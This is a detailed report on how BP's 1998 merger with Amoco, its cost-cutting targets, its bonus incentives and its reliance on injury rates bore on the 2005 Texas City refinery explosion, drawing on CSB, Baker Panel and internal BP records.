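# BP's 1998 merger with Amoco and the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion

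## The refinery, the merger and the terms needed to follow the case

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured another 180. All of the dead were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers. At 1:20 p.m., while operators were restarting part of a unit after maintenance, an overfilled distillation tower sent flammable liquid out of a vent stack, and the vapor exploded. Financial losses passed $1.5 billion, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the fullest account of the accident. BP had owned the refinery for a little over six years, since its merger with the American oil company Amoco, and this report considers how much that merger contributed to the explosion.

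The refinery was dangerous before BP arrived. Accidents there killed 23 people in the 30 years before the explosion, and Amoco owned it for most of that period. BP's ownership in 2005 is therefore not enough to blame the explosion partly on the merger. One also has to show that something changed under BP, that the change affected a protection that failed, and that Amoco would probably not have done the same if it had stayed independent. The last is the hardest to show because nobody can observe what an independent Amoco would have done.

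### The refinery and its owners

The refinery stands on a 1,200-acre site about 30 miles southeast of Houston. In 2005 it was the third-largest in the United States and BP's largest. It employed about 1,800 BP workers and could make about 10 million gallons of gasoline a day, roughly 2.5 percent of the gasoline sold in the country. About 800 contractors were also on site in March 2005 because several units were undergoing maintenance shutdowns.

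A refinery consists of process units, each a group of towers, furnaces, pumps and vessels that performs one step in turning crude oil into products. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies or fine them, counts 29 refining units and four chemical units at Texas City. When discussing inspections, it counts the unit that exploded plus 29 others, so "about 30" is a fair round number.

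The unit that exploded was the isomerization unit, or ISOM, which rearranged the molecules of light hydrocarbons to raise gasoline's octane rating. Amoco created it in 1985 by converting an older unit, and some of the equipment it kept dated from the 1950s. The tower that overfilled dated from 1976 and had a different use until the 1985 conversion. Amoco raised its capacity in 1986 and 1987. The vent stack and the drum beneath it were installed in the 1950s, and Amoco replaced them with similar equipment in 1997. BP inherited both the tower and the stack and ran them for six years before the explosion.

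The Pan American Refining Corporation opened the Texas City refinery in 1933. It later belonged to Standard Oil of Indiana, which took the name Amoco in 1985. BP sold the refinery to Marathon Petroleum in 2013.

### The merger

BP and Amoco announced their merger in August 1998 and completed it on 31 December. The new company, BP Amoco, moved corporate functions from Amoco's base in Chicago to London. In 2000 it bought ARCO (the Atlantic Richfield Company), another American oil company, and in 2001 it shortened its name to BP. For the people at Texas City, the 1998 merger was closer to a takeover, since the new company kept BP's headquarters, chief executive and management system.

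Sources date the merger to either 1998 or 1999, sometimes both in the same document, because it was completed on the last day of 1998. The CSB gives 31 December 1998 in its timeline, 1999 in its summary and "early 1999" in its discussion of organizational change. The difference matters only for annual figures, since 1998 was Amoco's last year at Texas City and 1999 was BP's first.

By the CSB's count, BP had one refinery in North America in 1998 and five after the two deals. Texas City and Whiting, Indiana, came from Amoco, Carson, California, and Cherry Point, Washington, came from ARCO, and Toledo, Ohio, was already BP's. The count includes only refineries BP kept, as it bought and sold others throughout the period. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker, reports that BP closed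 or sold more than ten refineries worldwide in about a decade. Over the same decade, BP's refining capacity in the United States more than doubled, largely through Amoco and ARCO. Each acquired refinery kept using its previous owner's engineering standards, so by the end of 2000 most of BP's American refining followed standards written by other companies.

### Two ways of running a refinery

Amoco managed safety centrally, under a senior vice president with a large corporate staff for health, safety and the environment. One group on that staff handled process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, and reported to the senior vice president in charge of the oil business. The group wrote detailed standards for the refineries, including guidelines for complying with the federal rules on hazardous chemicals.

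BP's management system was built around individual businesses. John Browne, who became chief executive in 1995, had developed it earlier while running BP's exploration and production arm. According to the Baker Panel, BP divided itself into business units and gave each unit's leader broad freedom to run it and direct responsibility for its results. The corporate center supported the units through specialist functions, networks and peer groups, but mostly didn't tell them how to do things. Senior people monitored the businesses below them but did not supervise them, and BP used individual performance contracts to motivate people.

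When BP and Amoco merged, the company created about 120 new business units, including the Texas City refinery. The Amoco refinery manager stayed on as its first business unit leader, BP's title for a manager who ran a site as a separate business. The business unit leader was responsible for the refinery's profit and loss as well as its operation and safety. Other oil companies divided these responsibilities differently. At ARCO, for example, a refinery manager had been responsible for operations but not for financial performance.

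A performance contract was a yearly agreement between a manager and his or her boss that set the results and milestones the manager should reach. Progress against them helped determine the manager's annual bonus. The targets came from the plans that the chief executive put to the board and were passed down through the refining business to the leader of each refinery, then as far as the superintendents two levels below. According to the CSB, financial results and cost reduction carried the most weight. Refinery employees also shared in a bonus plan tied to their refinery's targets. The bonus was typically worth about 6 percent of base pay for an hourly worker, while the plant manager's target was 40 percent.

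There is a reasonable case for running a company this way. Browne wrote of his managers, "We want them to be entrepreneurs, not bureaucrats," and when one named person is answerable for each refinery, a known problem is less likely to be nobody's responsibility. But that person also has to weigh a repair that might prevent a very rare accident against a cost target for the current year. Delaying the repair saves money immediately, while the added risk may not become apparent for a decade.

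The BP and Amoco models differed mainly in where they placed their safety specialists and who wrote the standards. BP did have a central safety policy, called Getting Health, Safety and the Environment Right, which it had introduced in 1997 with 91 mandatory expectations. Each business unit leader decided how to meet them and vouched to the chief executive for having done so. Amoco's process safety group in Chicago was not independent of the business either, since it reported to the executive who ran the oil side. BP disbanded the group after the merger.

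### Four terms

*Process safety* is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from a plant's equipment and chemicals. It covers equipment design, inspection and testing, alarms, operating procedures and staff training. Its aim is to avoid a *loss of containment*, the industry's term for an unplanned escape of material from equipment. In March 2004, for example, an inspection found significant corrosion under the insulation of the tower that would later overfill. In response, the refinery lowered the pressure at which the tower's relief valves would open from 70 pounds per square inch or more to about 40.

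*Personal safety* is the prevention of individual injuries such as falls and burns. At Texas City much of this work consisted of watching people do their jobs and telling them at once about hazards or broken rules. Observers there reported 48,000 such observations in 2004. Companies usually measure personal safety by an injury rate, which in the United States takes the form

injury rate = (recordable injuries × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

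where 200,000 hours is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. If the refinery's 1,800 employees each worked 2,000 hours, they would work 3.6 million hours between them, and ten recordable injuries would give a rate of about 0.56. A tower that overfills without hurting anyone adds nothing to this number, and neither does an alarm that no longer works. Deaths hardly register either. The official rate leaves them out, and BP's version counted a death the same as an injury.

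An *organizational accident* is a rare, severe accident with many causes, arising from decisions at several levels of an organization. The term comes from the psychologist James Reason, and the CSB applies it to Texas City. Operators overfilled the tower, site staff had placed trailers close to the unit, Amoco and then BP had kept an old type of vent stack in service, and executives in London had set targets for cutting costs. The CSB modeled its inquiry on the investigation into the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The *Columbia* investigation board had warned that investigators who look only at the broken part and the person most directly involved will recommend replacing the part and retraining people, and leave the underlying problem unfixed.

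However, because this approach counts decisions at every level as causes, the merger can easily be added to the list even though it is hard to say how much it contributed to the explosion.

*Management of change* is a formal review of the hazards a change may create, done before the change is made. At Texas City, the person proposing a change opened a review, and a team then analyzed the hazards, using a checklist for minor changes and a more systematic study for major ones. A superintendent was supposed to authorize the change only after the team's safety recommendations had been dealt with. The refinery put 1,500 to 2,000 changes a year through this system.

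A small change in the ISOM unit shows the purpose of a management of change review. In 1998 a hazard study recommended locking open a valve on the overflow line of the drum beneath the vent stack, so that a large flow of liquid would not build up pressure behind it. Staff chained the valve open without a review. The line led to the sewer, and industry guidance advises against putting flammable liquids that evaporate easily into a sewer. The change solved the pressure problem but may have increased the danger of flammable liquid entering the sewer, and a review would have been a chance to notice that.

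Federal rules require such reviews for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but not for mergers, reorganizations, or changes to staffing or budgets. Texas City's own policy also covered changes in personnel, staffing and organization. Organizational change review means applying the same method to changes in personnel, staffing, budgets or organization, including mergers.

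### Who investigated, and with what access

Four bodies examined the accident or the company behind it, including the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) conducted its own inquiry alongside OSHA's. In August 2005, five months into that inquiry, the CSB urged BP to commission the independent review that became the Baker Panel.

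| Investigation | Who ran it | Access | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP's own inquiry (the Mogford Report, December 2005) | BP executive John Mogford, with salaried and hourly staff from Texas City and people from other BP businesses | Company insiders, using BP's own method for finding root causes | Establish the circumstances and root causes, and recommend how to prevent a repeat |
| OSHA (settlement with BP, September 2005) | The federal workplace safety regulator | Power to inspect, cite and fine; no comprehensive inspection of the refinery's other 29 units | Decide whether BP had broken safety rules |
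| CSB (March 2007) | An independent federal agency | 370 interviews, over 30,000 documents, control-system data, tests of the instruments | Find the technical and organizational causes, including the parts played by BP's London management and by OSHA |
| Baker Panel (January 2007) | Eleven outside members, whom BP appointed on the CSB's recommendation | Over 700 interviews, over 340,000 pages, a workforce survey; no subpoena power and no testimony under oath | Assess safety oversight and culture at all five US refineries, without assigning blame or seeking the explosion's root causes |

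None of the four was meant to separate the merger's effects from the conditions BP inherited from Amoco, so any attempt to do so has to rely on evidence they gathered for other purposes.

The evidence is uneven. The Baker Panel relied on BP's cooperation, which it describes as good, but BP's lawyers attended the interviews with corporate managers and the senior managers at each refinery. BP also declined to hand over individual performance contracts, which were central to the management system it brought to Texas City, and offered some examples and oral briefings instead. Nobody carried out a general search of BP's email for the Panel. The CSB cites internal emails directly, so its record is better on what a particular executive ordered or knew.

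The Baker Panel gave the same survey at all five refineries in the same year, and 7,451 of the 10,298 employees and contractors took part. Two of the refineries had come from Amoco, two from ARCO, and one had been BP's before either deal, so the results allow at least a rough comparison between refineries with different pasts under the same owner. The Panel had no equivalent data from any other company, and it says it cannot judge whether BP's process safety was better or worse than anyone else's.

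## Financial records: what was cut at Texas City before and after the merger

Spending at the Texas City refinery had been falling for about six years when BP took over, and in BP's first year it fell faster. The evidence comes from internal BP documents that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quoted at length in its report. Several date from 2002, when managers were trying to work out why the refinery was in such bad shape. The documents contain mostly percentages, with few dollar amounts and no year-by-year series, but they are enough to divide the fall in fixed costs roughly between Amoco and BP.

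### What the figures measure

BP's budget categories overlapped. Fixed cash costs, including pay, training and routine maintenance, do not vary with output. Capital spending pays for new or replacement equipment. BP's "total maintenance" included routine maintenance, turnarounds (planned shutdowns for inspection and repair), and the capital spending needed to meet safety standards and keep the plant running safely. A routine pump repair therefore counts as both a fixed cost and maintenance, so adding up the percentages below would count some cuts twice.

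| Spending | Fall | Period | Annual budgets after 1992 under Amoco / BP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | 52% | 1992 to 1999 | 6 / 1 |
| Total maintenance | 41% | 1992 to 1999 | 6 / 1 |
| All capital spending | 84% | 1992 to 2000 | 6 / 2 |
| Capital for health, safety, environment and safe operation | 78% | 1992 to 2002 | 6 / 4 |
| Fixed cash costs, adjusted for inflation | 23.2% | 1998 to 1999 | 0 / 1 |
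| Capital for safe operation and legal compliance | 45% ($33 million) | 1998 to 1999 | 0 / 1 |

All four long-run figures extend past the merger at the end of 1998, so none covers Amoco's ownership alone. The capital figures are the hardest to interpret because a refinery may spend heavily on one project and then very little for several years. If 1992 was a year of big projects, the 84 percent fall would overstate the neglect that followed. Fixed costs are probably a better guide because they consist largely of pay and routine work, which change less from year to year.

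### Dividing the fall between Amoco and BP

The 52 percent fall in fixed costs ends in 1999. A separate BP presentation puts the fall between 1998 and 1999 at 23.2 percent. Together they give the missing figure for 1998, Amoco's last year. If the 1992 level is 100, then

1999 level = 100 − 52 = 48

1998 level = 48 ÷ (1 − 0.232) = 62.5

Fixed costs fell by 37.5 points in Amoco's last six years and by 14.5 points in BP's first year, so about 72 percent of the total drop came before the merger.

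BP cut faster, though. Amoco's cut from 100 to 62.5 over six years averaged about 7.5 percent a year, so BP's first-year cut was about three times as deep as Amoco's average. The CSB gives no yearly figures for Amoco, so one of its years may have been just as severe. If an independent Amoco had kept to its average pace, it would have reached BP's 1999 level some time in 2002, which would mean the merger brought the cut forward by two or three years. But Amoco might have decided that it had cut enough, or it might have started cutting faster.

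The CSB notes that the 23.2 percent is adjusted for inflation, but it doesn't say whether the 52 percent is. If the 52 percent is not adjusted, the calculation above slightly understates Amoco's share of the fall. Assuming inflation of 2 percent a year, that share would rise from 72 percent to about 74 percent with everything in ordinary dollars, or to about 78 percent with everything in constant prices.

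The two figures also come from different documents, written about three months apart, which may matter more. One covers the "business unit" and the other the refinery, so they may not include exactly the same people and costs. The split is best read as roughly three-quarters Amoco and one-quarter BP.

The CSB does not give comparable figures for capital spending or total maintenance in the single year after the merger, so the same calculation is not possible for them. The closest available figure is the cut of $33 million, or 45 percent, in capital for safe operation and legal compliance, which implies that spending fell from about $73 million in 1998 to about $40 million in 1999. Whatever Amoco had done to this budget earlier, BP's first budget cut nearly half of what Amoco was still spending in its last year.

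### From a company target to a refinery budget

In 1999 BP's chief executive, John Browne, set goals for the newly merged company that included cutting each business unit's cash costs to at least 25 percent below their 1998 level by 2001 and taking $1.4 billion out of refining and marketing worldwide over three years. The head of refining and marketing passed the 25 percent goal on to the refining executives and told them to treat it as a directive more than a loose target. In July 1999 the leaders of the Texas City site repeated the goal in a message to staff.

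Texas City had written its own cost strategy that same month. The plan was to "aggressively drive costs out of the system" and to do it faster than other refiners, by reducing staff, hiring outside firms and dropping turnaround work that managers considered unnecessary. The list of things cut included:

- turnarounds and plant maintenance
- maintenance, engineering, supervision and inspection staff
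- the central training organization and training courses
- fire drills and safety committee meetings

Some accounts date the 25 percent cut to 1999 and others to 1998 through 2000. As Browne worded it, the business units had until 2001. Texas City cut 23.2 percent in the first year, almost the whole three-year target. BP in London set the size of the cut, but at least some of the speed seems to have been the refinery's own decision. The refinery's leader had also run it for Amoco, but now had a bonus that depended partly on cutting costs.

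At another refinery, the business unit leader considered a further 25 percent cut unsafe after the cuts of the 1990s and refused to make it in full. The same objection applied to Texas City, where fixed costs had already fallen by more than a third since 1992. Managers usually make the least painful cuts first, so a second cut of the same percentage is likely to do more damage.

The target was also the same for well-kept and worn-out refineries. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, criticized this in her testimony to Congress, arguing that an across-the-board cut was particularly imprudent given the age and condition of some of the plants BP had just acquired (Merritt, 2007, *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt*). BP's own reviewers later similarly concluded that the cuts had not taken account of Texas City's specific maintenance needs.

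Some of the cuts affected the unit that exploded. In a statement issued with its report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) linked the 1999 cut to a reduction from two control board operators to one for the ISOM area. The refinery later gave the remaining operator a third process unit to watch, in 2003 according to the statement and in 2001 according to Merritt. A 2003 BP hazard review recommended a second board operator during startups, but the refinery did not act on it.

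The refinery also cut training. *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast* (Snow, 2006) reports preliminary CSB findings that the central training staff fell from 30 people in 1997 to 8 in 2004. (The final report gives the first figure as 28.) The training department's budget fell by half between 1998 and 2004, and the trainer assigned to the ISOM unit spent only 5 percent of the working week on training. Because the staff count starts in 1997, some of those jobs may have been cut in Amoco's last year, but the budget was halved entirely under BP.

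Amoco and BP both saved money on the vent stack that released the liquid, so the reluctance to pay for a safer system predated the merger. When Amoco replaced the stack and its drum in 1997, it kept the old design partly to "maintain profits," since changing it could have triggered stricter federal emission standards. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the system to a flare, which catches liquid in a drum and burns the vapor, but the refinery chose a cheaper option. The CSB concluded that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

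### The 2002 study and the question from London

At the end of 2001 a new director arrived from London to run BP's South Houston site, a group of five businesses that included the refinery. The director found the refinery's infrastructure and equipment "in complete decline". After consulting managers in London, the director ordered a study of the refinery's mechanical condition, training, safety and economic prospects. BP staff called it the Veba study because BP had done a similar one at Veba, a German company it had recently acquired.

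The reviewers, who finished in August 2002, counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001 and wrote of "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident." Many inspections were overdue, and staff cuts had led to high overtime and absenteeism. The refinery was in the bottom quarter of an industry ranking for reliability and near the bottom among BP's own refineries. The reviewers rated its personal safety performance as excellent.

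They recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance, mostly on infrastructure, meaning the storage tanks, docks and utilities that serve the process units. They had also found mechanical problems in the process units but did not estimate the cost of fixing them. They recommended a further study of what those units needed, which BP never carried out. This limits what can be inferred from the $235 million, because the ISOM unit was a process unit, and most of the money would have gone elsewhere even if BP had approved the full amount at once.

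The study prompted BP's vice president for refining to ask how the site had "gotten into such a poor state." In response, the October 2002 *Texas City Refinery Retrospective Analysis*, the source of all four long-run figures in the table, concluded that the refinery's problems with equipment condition and reliability were "clearly linked to the reduction in maintenance spending over the last decade." It singled out the 25 percent cut after the merger and described a culture in which people accepted cost reductions without challenge and did not speak up when the cuts affected the equipment.

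This is strong evidence that senior people at BP had a written account of the connection between budgets and equipment more than two years before the explosion. It is weaker evidence of how much damage each cut did. Spending and reliability were both poor over the same decade, but the quoted passages do not trace particular failures to particular budgets. The refinery also ranked in the lowest group for operational availability throughout 1992 to 2002, so it was already unreliable before most of the recorded cuts, and something besides those cuts must have contributed.

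A BP team explaining a bad situation had an obvious reason to blame the previous owner, and by looking back ten years it did put most of the blame there. But the team also named BP's own cut, which its readers in London had ordered, and this makes its finding more credible.

### Repair money and savings targets at the same time

On 17 October 2002, eleven days before the date on the retrospective analysis, the vice president for refining wrote to the business unit leaders that refining was financially in "crisis mode" and needed to curb spending. The manager of Texas City's West Plant, which contained the ISOM unit, told supervisors that safety should not suffer and then ordered cuts, including a halt to new training courses.

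For the next two years the refinery often ran programs to increase spending and programs to cut it at the same time. In 2003 its managers responded to the Veba study with a plan called SHIFT (South Houston Infrastructure for Tomorrow). They proposed spending $150 million over five years, a little under two-thirds of what the study had recommended, including $50 million to inspect and repair piping. Again, the plan had no specific request for the process units. A slide attributed the site's "intolerable risk situation" to culture and money.

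Also in August 2003, refinery officials began the Repositioning Project at the request of BP's refining management, which considered Texas City a poor use of capital. The project team calculated that the refinery produced 10 percent of BP's worldwide refining profit but took 18 percent of the capital BP spent on environmental and safety compliance. The team looked for more than $30 million in capital cuts and an extra $140 million a year in operating profit. BP's corporate strategy was also to limit capital spending on refining because of the business's "volatility."

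The 10 and 18 percent figures do not show that Texas City was getting more than it needed. An old refinery with overdue repairs will need more compliance money for each dollar of profit than a newer one. Judging refineries by that ratio makes the ones in the worst condition look like the least attractive investments.

A BP audit in September 2003 described the resulting budgeting habit as a "checkbook mentality." Managers spent whatever money was in the account and did not increase the budget to match the risks they had identified. Staff who reviewed maintenance that year reported that budget constraints had prevented most of the actions they identified. The West Plant's representatives wrote that when costs were cut during a turnaround, "usually reliability improvements are cut."

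### Why higher spending did not mean safer equipment

BP's best reply came in October 2006, when its spokesman Ronnie Chappell told Snow that maintenance spending at Texas City had risen 40 percent over the previous five years and was above the industry average per barrel. He added that BP's own inquiry had not identified past budget decisions or a lack of spending as a critical factor or immediate cause of the accident.

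The CSB agrees that total maintenance spending rose, by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004. The NZ Herald gives the same figure for the rise from 2002 to 2004. The dispute is therefore over how far spending had recovered and what the money bought.

Total maintenance spending fell 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, to 59 percent of its 1992 level. A 40 percent rise from there would bring it to about 83 percent. If BP's spokesman and the 2002 reviewers were counting the same things, and the 40 percent rise started from close to the 1999 level, spending in the years before the explosion had still not returned to its 1992 level, even before allowing for inflation.

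Much of the added money went on things that had already broken. The 2002 reviewers attributed the increases between 2000 and 2002 mainly to overruns from "fire-fighting unplanned events," such as a pipe failure that forced a unit to shut down, and to new energy and environmental projects. The CSB found that unplanned shutdowns and mechanical failures also accounted for a significant part of the later 33 percent increase. Don Holmstrom, who led the investigation, said in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board statement that the 2004 increase went largely on environmental requirements and on responding to accidents and outages. The ISOM area superintendent reported that "numerous equipment failures" had pushed the budget over its limit.

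Neglect can raise maintenance spending, because repairs after an accident add to it even though they may leave the equipment no safer than it was before it deteriorated. In March 2004, a pipe leading out of a furnace ruptured in Ultraformer 4, another unit in the West Plant, and the fire caused $30 million in damage. An inspector had recommended examining that piping in 2003, but nobody did. Near the end of a turnaround, workers found that a section of pipe had thinned, and the refinery restarted the unit without repairing it. BP's investigators described an "intimidation to meet schedule and budget." The damage nearly equaled what the refinery had saved by cutting its safety and compliance capital in 1999.

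The other part of BP's defense is the benchmarks from Solomon Associates, a firm that compares refineries on measures such as operating cost, staffing and reliability. BP used Solomon's figures to set goals and allocate money. By Solomon's comparison, Texas City spent more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity, and in 2004 the refinery's managers set a goal of closing this "25 percent gap."

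Solomon also measured mechanical availability, the share of time a refinery can run after subtracting downtime for maintenance. Although Texas City spent more than its peers, it ranked last of 29 Gulf Coast refineries on this measure in 2004 and 79th of 82 nationally.

Texas City may have had enough money and spent it badly. The site's managers partly thought so, blaming "poorly directed historic investment" and the plant's costly layout. Or years of deferred work may have made the refinery expensive to keep running, so that spending only as much as a well-kept refinery would have let the backlog grow. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. Neither supports cutting maintenance to the peer average before dealing with the failures, and Solomon's figures included no measure of process safety that might have shown the danger of doing so.

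More money would not have fixed every problem. Before the ISOM startup in March 2005, managers knew that a level transmitter, a sight glass and a pressure valve on the tower were malfunctioning, but the refinery started the unit without repairing them. The CSB attributes this to a lack of time left in the turnaround schedule. Such decisions have little effect on a maintenance budget, so it is impossible to tell from budget totals alone whether the equipment was safe.

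In July 2004 the refinery's leaders told BP's head of refining and marketing that, where possible, they would buy less new equipment and rely on "more people-dependent and operational controls." They acknowledged that this would leave staff working within a "shrinking margin for human error," and that it could succeed only if BP invested in its people. By then the central training department was down to eight people.

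### The 25 percent "challenge" for 2005

Texas City made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, the most of any BP refinery. Three major accidents there that year killed three workers. Late in the year, BP's refining leadership set its refineries a "challenge" to cut their 2005 budgets by 25 percent.

The first budget documents for Texas City applied the 25 percent cut to capital spending, including money for legal compliance, health and safety, and keeping the plant in safe working order. The business unit leader, who had found the site in decline in 2002, asked for more money because of the refinery's condition. Refining managers at first refused, but the leader argued that the cut was too deep and eventually won back less than half of it, leaving a cut of more than 12.5 percent. Merritt therefore describes the 25 percent cut as "partially realized."

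Unlike in 1999, BP alone was responsible for this decision, since Amoco had been gone for six years. BP's executives had also by then received reports linking earlier cuts to the condition of the equipment. This time the refinery's leader objected and won a concession, so a BP target could be negotiated. The 2002 reviewers had described the refinery as accepting cuts without challenge, which may help explain why it went so far toward meeting the 1999 target.

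The 2005 cut is less useful for explaining the explosion, because it had been in force for less than three months when the tower overfilled. The tower's faulty instruments, the single board operator and the old vent stack all predated it. The cut's most immediate effect may have been on morale. The business unit leader reported that news of it had damaged workers' belief that managers were sincere about changing the safety culture.

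On 15 February 2005, five weeks before the explosion, the refinery's managers presented their position to two senior refining executives visiting Houston. They graded the site's mechanical availability a "D," listed the cuts and the sums restored, and asked for another $41 million back in the 2006 budget.

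## Audits, indicators and staff surveys: what was known before and after the explosion

Texas City's recordable injury rate, the safety measure BP watched most closely, was about a third of the U.S. refining industry average before the explosion. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining and marketing that the rate was their "best ever." Over the same period the refinery leaked more often and fell behind on its process safety work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board drew on BP's own records for much of this, so people inside the company had the bad numbers too.

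### Injuries and leaks

Loss of containment incidents at Texas City rose 52 percent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery also tracked process safety actions, the tasks that managers assign after a hazard review, an audit or an investigation. It aimed to close 90 percent of them on schedule, and closed 95 percent in 2002 but 79 percent in 2004. By the end of 2004, the refinery had closed only 33 percent of the actions arising from investigations of process safety incidents, and the ISOM unit had closed 31 percent.

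An injury rate can improve while these figures worsen because the two measure different events with different causes. Watching people work and correcting what they do can prevent falls and cuts, but it does not fix the corroded pipes and worn valves that cause leaks. The observation program at Texas City did not usually cover equipment or management systems.

In September 2004, hot water and steam burned three workers who were opening a pipe, and two of them died. The official injury rate would have counted only the survivor, because it excluded deaths.

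Personal safety and process safety don't have to diverge. In *The impact of the BP baker report*, Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues (2011) surveyed subscribers to a process safety mailing list in 2009. Of the 331 who had read at least some of the Baker Panel's report, 254 thought the two went together and 39 thought them unrelated. A careful company may well achieve both. Managers at Texas City measured both but rewarded only personal safety.

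The leak figures are also imperfect, because a rising count can mean that staff are reporting more leaks, and a falling closure rate can mean that investigators are assigning more actions. The financial losses are harder to explain this way. In August 2004 the refinery's process safety manager told the plant's managers that Texas City had lost $136 million to process safety incidents so far that year, more than 90 percent of such losses across BP's refineries. Its share over five years was 45 percent. Underreporting also seems a bigger risk than overreporting, since the refinery's 2005 safety plan listed staff "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key risk. The same fear could have made the injury rate look lower than it was.

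Both series start in 2002, three years after BP took over, so they show little about the merger's effect. The 2002 study counted just over 80 releases in two years, but it almost certainly used a narrower definition, so its count cannot extend the series backward. The figures show a decline under BP, but not whether Amoco's last years were better or worse.

### What the bonus paid for

BP's bonus plan for refinery staff gave 50 percent of its weight to "cost leadership" and 10 percent to safety. In 2003 and 2004, its only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. For an hourly worker with a typical bonus of 6 percent of base pay, cost results were worth about 3 percent of pay and safety about 0.6 percent. Managers' performance contracts were similar, usually giving less than 20 percent of their weight to health, safety and environmental measures, none of which measured process safety.

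The bonus formula included the closure of process safety actions until BP removed it in 2003. The process safety manager said that the closure rate had fallen since then. The change may well have contributed, since the timing fits and people tend to do more of what they are paid to do, but the evidence is limited to one manager's opinion and two annual figures. The refinery also went through a reorganization and several serious accidents in those years, any of which could have slowed the work or added to it.

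If the manager was right, the merger was at most an indirect cause. It brought the refinery into BP's pay system, but BP removed the measure from that system more than four years later, and could have kept it.

The injury rate also affected decisions in London. According to BP's vice president for health and safety in refining, executives considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. This is better evidence that the wrong indicator did harm than the bonus formula is, because it links the injury rate to a particular decision.

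Three workers died at the Texas City refinery in 2004. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the business unit leader told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever" and credited their safety efforts with persuading BP's vice president for refining to raise the site's bonus scores.

BP's specialists knew that injury rates were a poor guide to process safety. In 2004 the Texas City process safety manager and two BP colleagues warned, in an article on accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, that counting days away from work did not give a good indication of it. The distinction between injury rates and process safety was also familiar outside BP. Of the 331 readers in the survey by Rodríguez and colleagues, 210 said they had been aware of it "to a great extent" before the accident, though they were asked four years later and may have overstated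 what they knew.

### The warnings, from 2001 to March 2005

In 2001, Texas City managers said in a presentation that without significant improvement a worker would die within three or four years. They blamed unsafe acts for 90 percent of injuries and asked more staff to join the observation program.

That year a team from other BP sites also spent a week auditing process safety. The auditors found that 9 percent of the recommendations from hazard reviews were still open, some of them since 1993. Some of this work had therefore gone undone for more than five years under Amoco and another two under BP. The auditors also found outdated operating procedures and changes that units had made without a management of change review.

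After the 2002 study raised the possibility of a major accident, another BP audit team visited in September 2003. It rated personal safety as strong and the condition of the equipment as poor, and noted that managers did not step in when safety actions went overdue. Its first recommendation was that the site's leaders stop tolerating exceptions to BP's safety standards. The leader of the South Houston site was disappointed, because "many things have shown up before." In response to the audit, the refinery set up a program called Compliance Delivery, which focused on workers' behavior even though the auditors had aimed their recommendation mainly at managers.

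March 2004 brought three more warnings:

- Process safety auditors found that many relief valves lacked engineering documents, a problem the refinery had known about for roughly ten years. One in five open process safety actions was overdue, and newly appointed managers and supervisors had no specific training for their jobs.
- BP staff investigating the Ultraformer 4 fire, including the refinery's own maintenance manager, concluded that people justified putting off repairs, that nobody encouraged bad news, and that the site's incentives might lead people to hide mistakes.
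- BP's internal auditors in London reviewed 35 safety audits from across the company and found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 of the business units. They also found that units did not understand or address major hazards.

The relief valve problem, like the open recommendations from 1993, went back to Amoco. But the London review covered oil and gas production as well as refining, so the weak safety leadership it found was common in BP, not just at an old Amoco refinery. BP's head of refining and marketing responded by ordering reviews of vehicle safety and of rules for hazardous jobs such as lifting and working at heights.

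In September 2004, a presentation at a meeting of BP's refining leaders classed Texas City as high risk. In November, the refinery's leaders called all the site's supervisors to a meeting and showed them photographs of the 23 workers who had died there since 1974. One slide was titled "Texas City is not a safe place to work." The speakers mentioned process safety, but most of the actions they proposed were about following work rules.

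The health and safety manager wrote in an email on 20 February 2005, "I truly believe that we are on the verge of something bigger happening." The refinery's safety plan, dated 15 March, eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months."

That last warning took less foresight than it seems to. The refinery had 23 deaths in 30 years, an average of about 0.77 a year, or 1.15 in 18 months. Anyone who knew this history could have made the same forecast in almost any year, especially after three deaths in 2004. The warning did not identify the unit or the kind of accident, and neither process safety audit had a finding specific to the ISOM unit.

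Hindsight also affects which documents investigators quote. A large, old refinery generates many audits, and most will contain something alarming. Without similar audits from refineries that did not have a disaster, it is hard to know how unusual Texas City's were.

The most specific warning was in data that nobody reviewed. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its level transmitter in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report this and managers did not check the computer records. The vent system had also been involved in eight earlier incidents, two of which the refinery investigated as safety incidents. A week-long audit of management systems would probably have missed all of this, but a routine report on how often towers went outside their limits would have caught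 it. The process safety group was planning to track that measure.

Auditors reported overdue actions in 2001, 2003 and 2004, and the refinery mostly responded by trying to change how workers behaved. Hindsight can't explain how often the same findings recurred, and a reader who knew nothing of the explosion could see that the response did not match the problem.

### The Telos survey

In late 2004 the business unit leader commissioned the Telos Group, a consulting firm, to study the refinery's safety culture and asked for the "brutal facts." The consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including 69 supervisors and members of the leadership team. If everyone surveyed worked at the refinery, they made up about 60 percent of its BP staff. Telos reported in January 2005, before the explosion could influence the answers, so its study is the best evidence of what staff believed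 beforehand.

Staff told Telos that the site rewarded production and staying within budget above all. They described poor training, understaffing, and investigations that stopped at operator error. The consultants wrote that they had never seen such "intensity of worry" about a catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment. Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a major accident.

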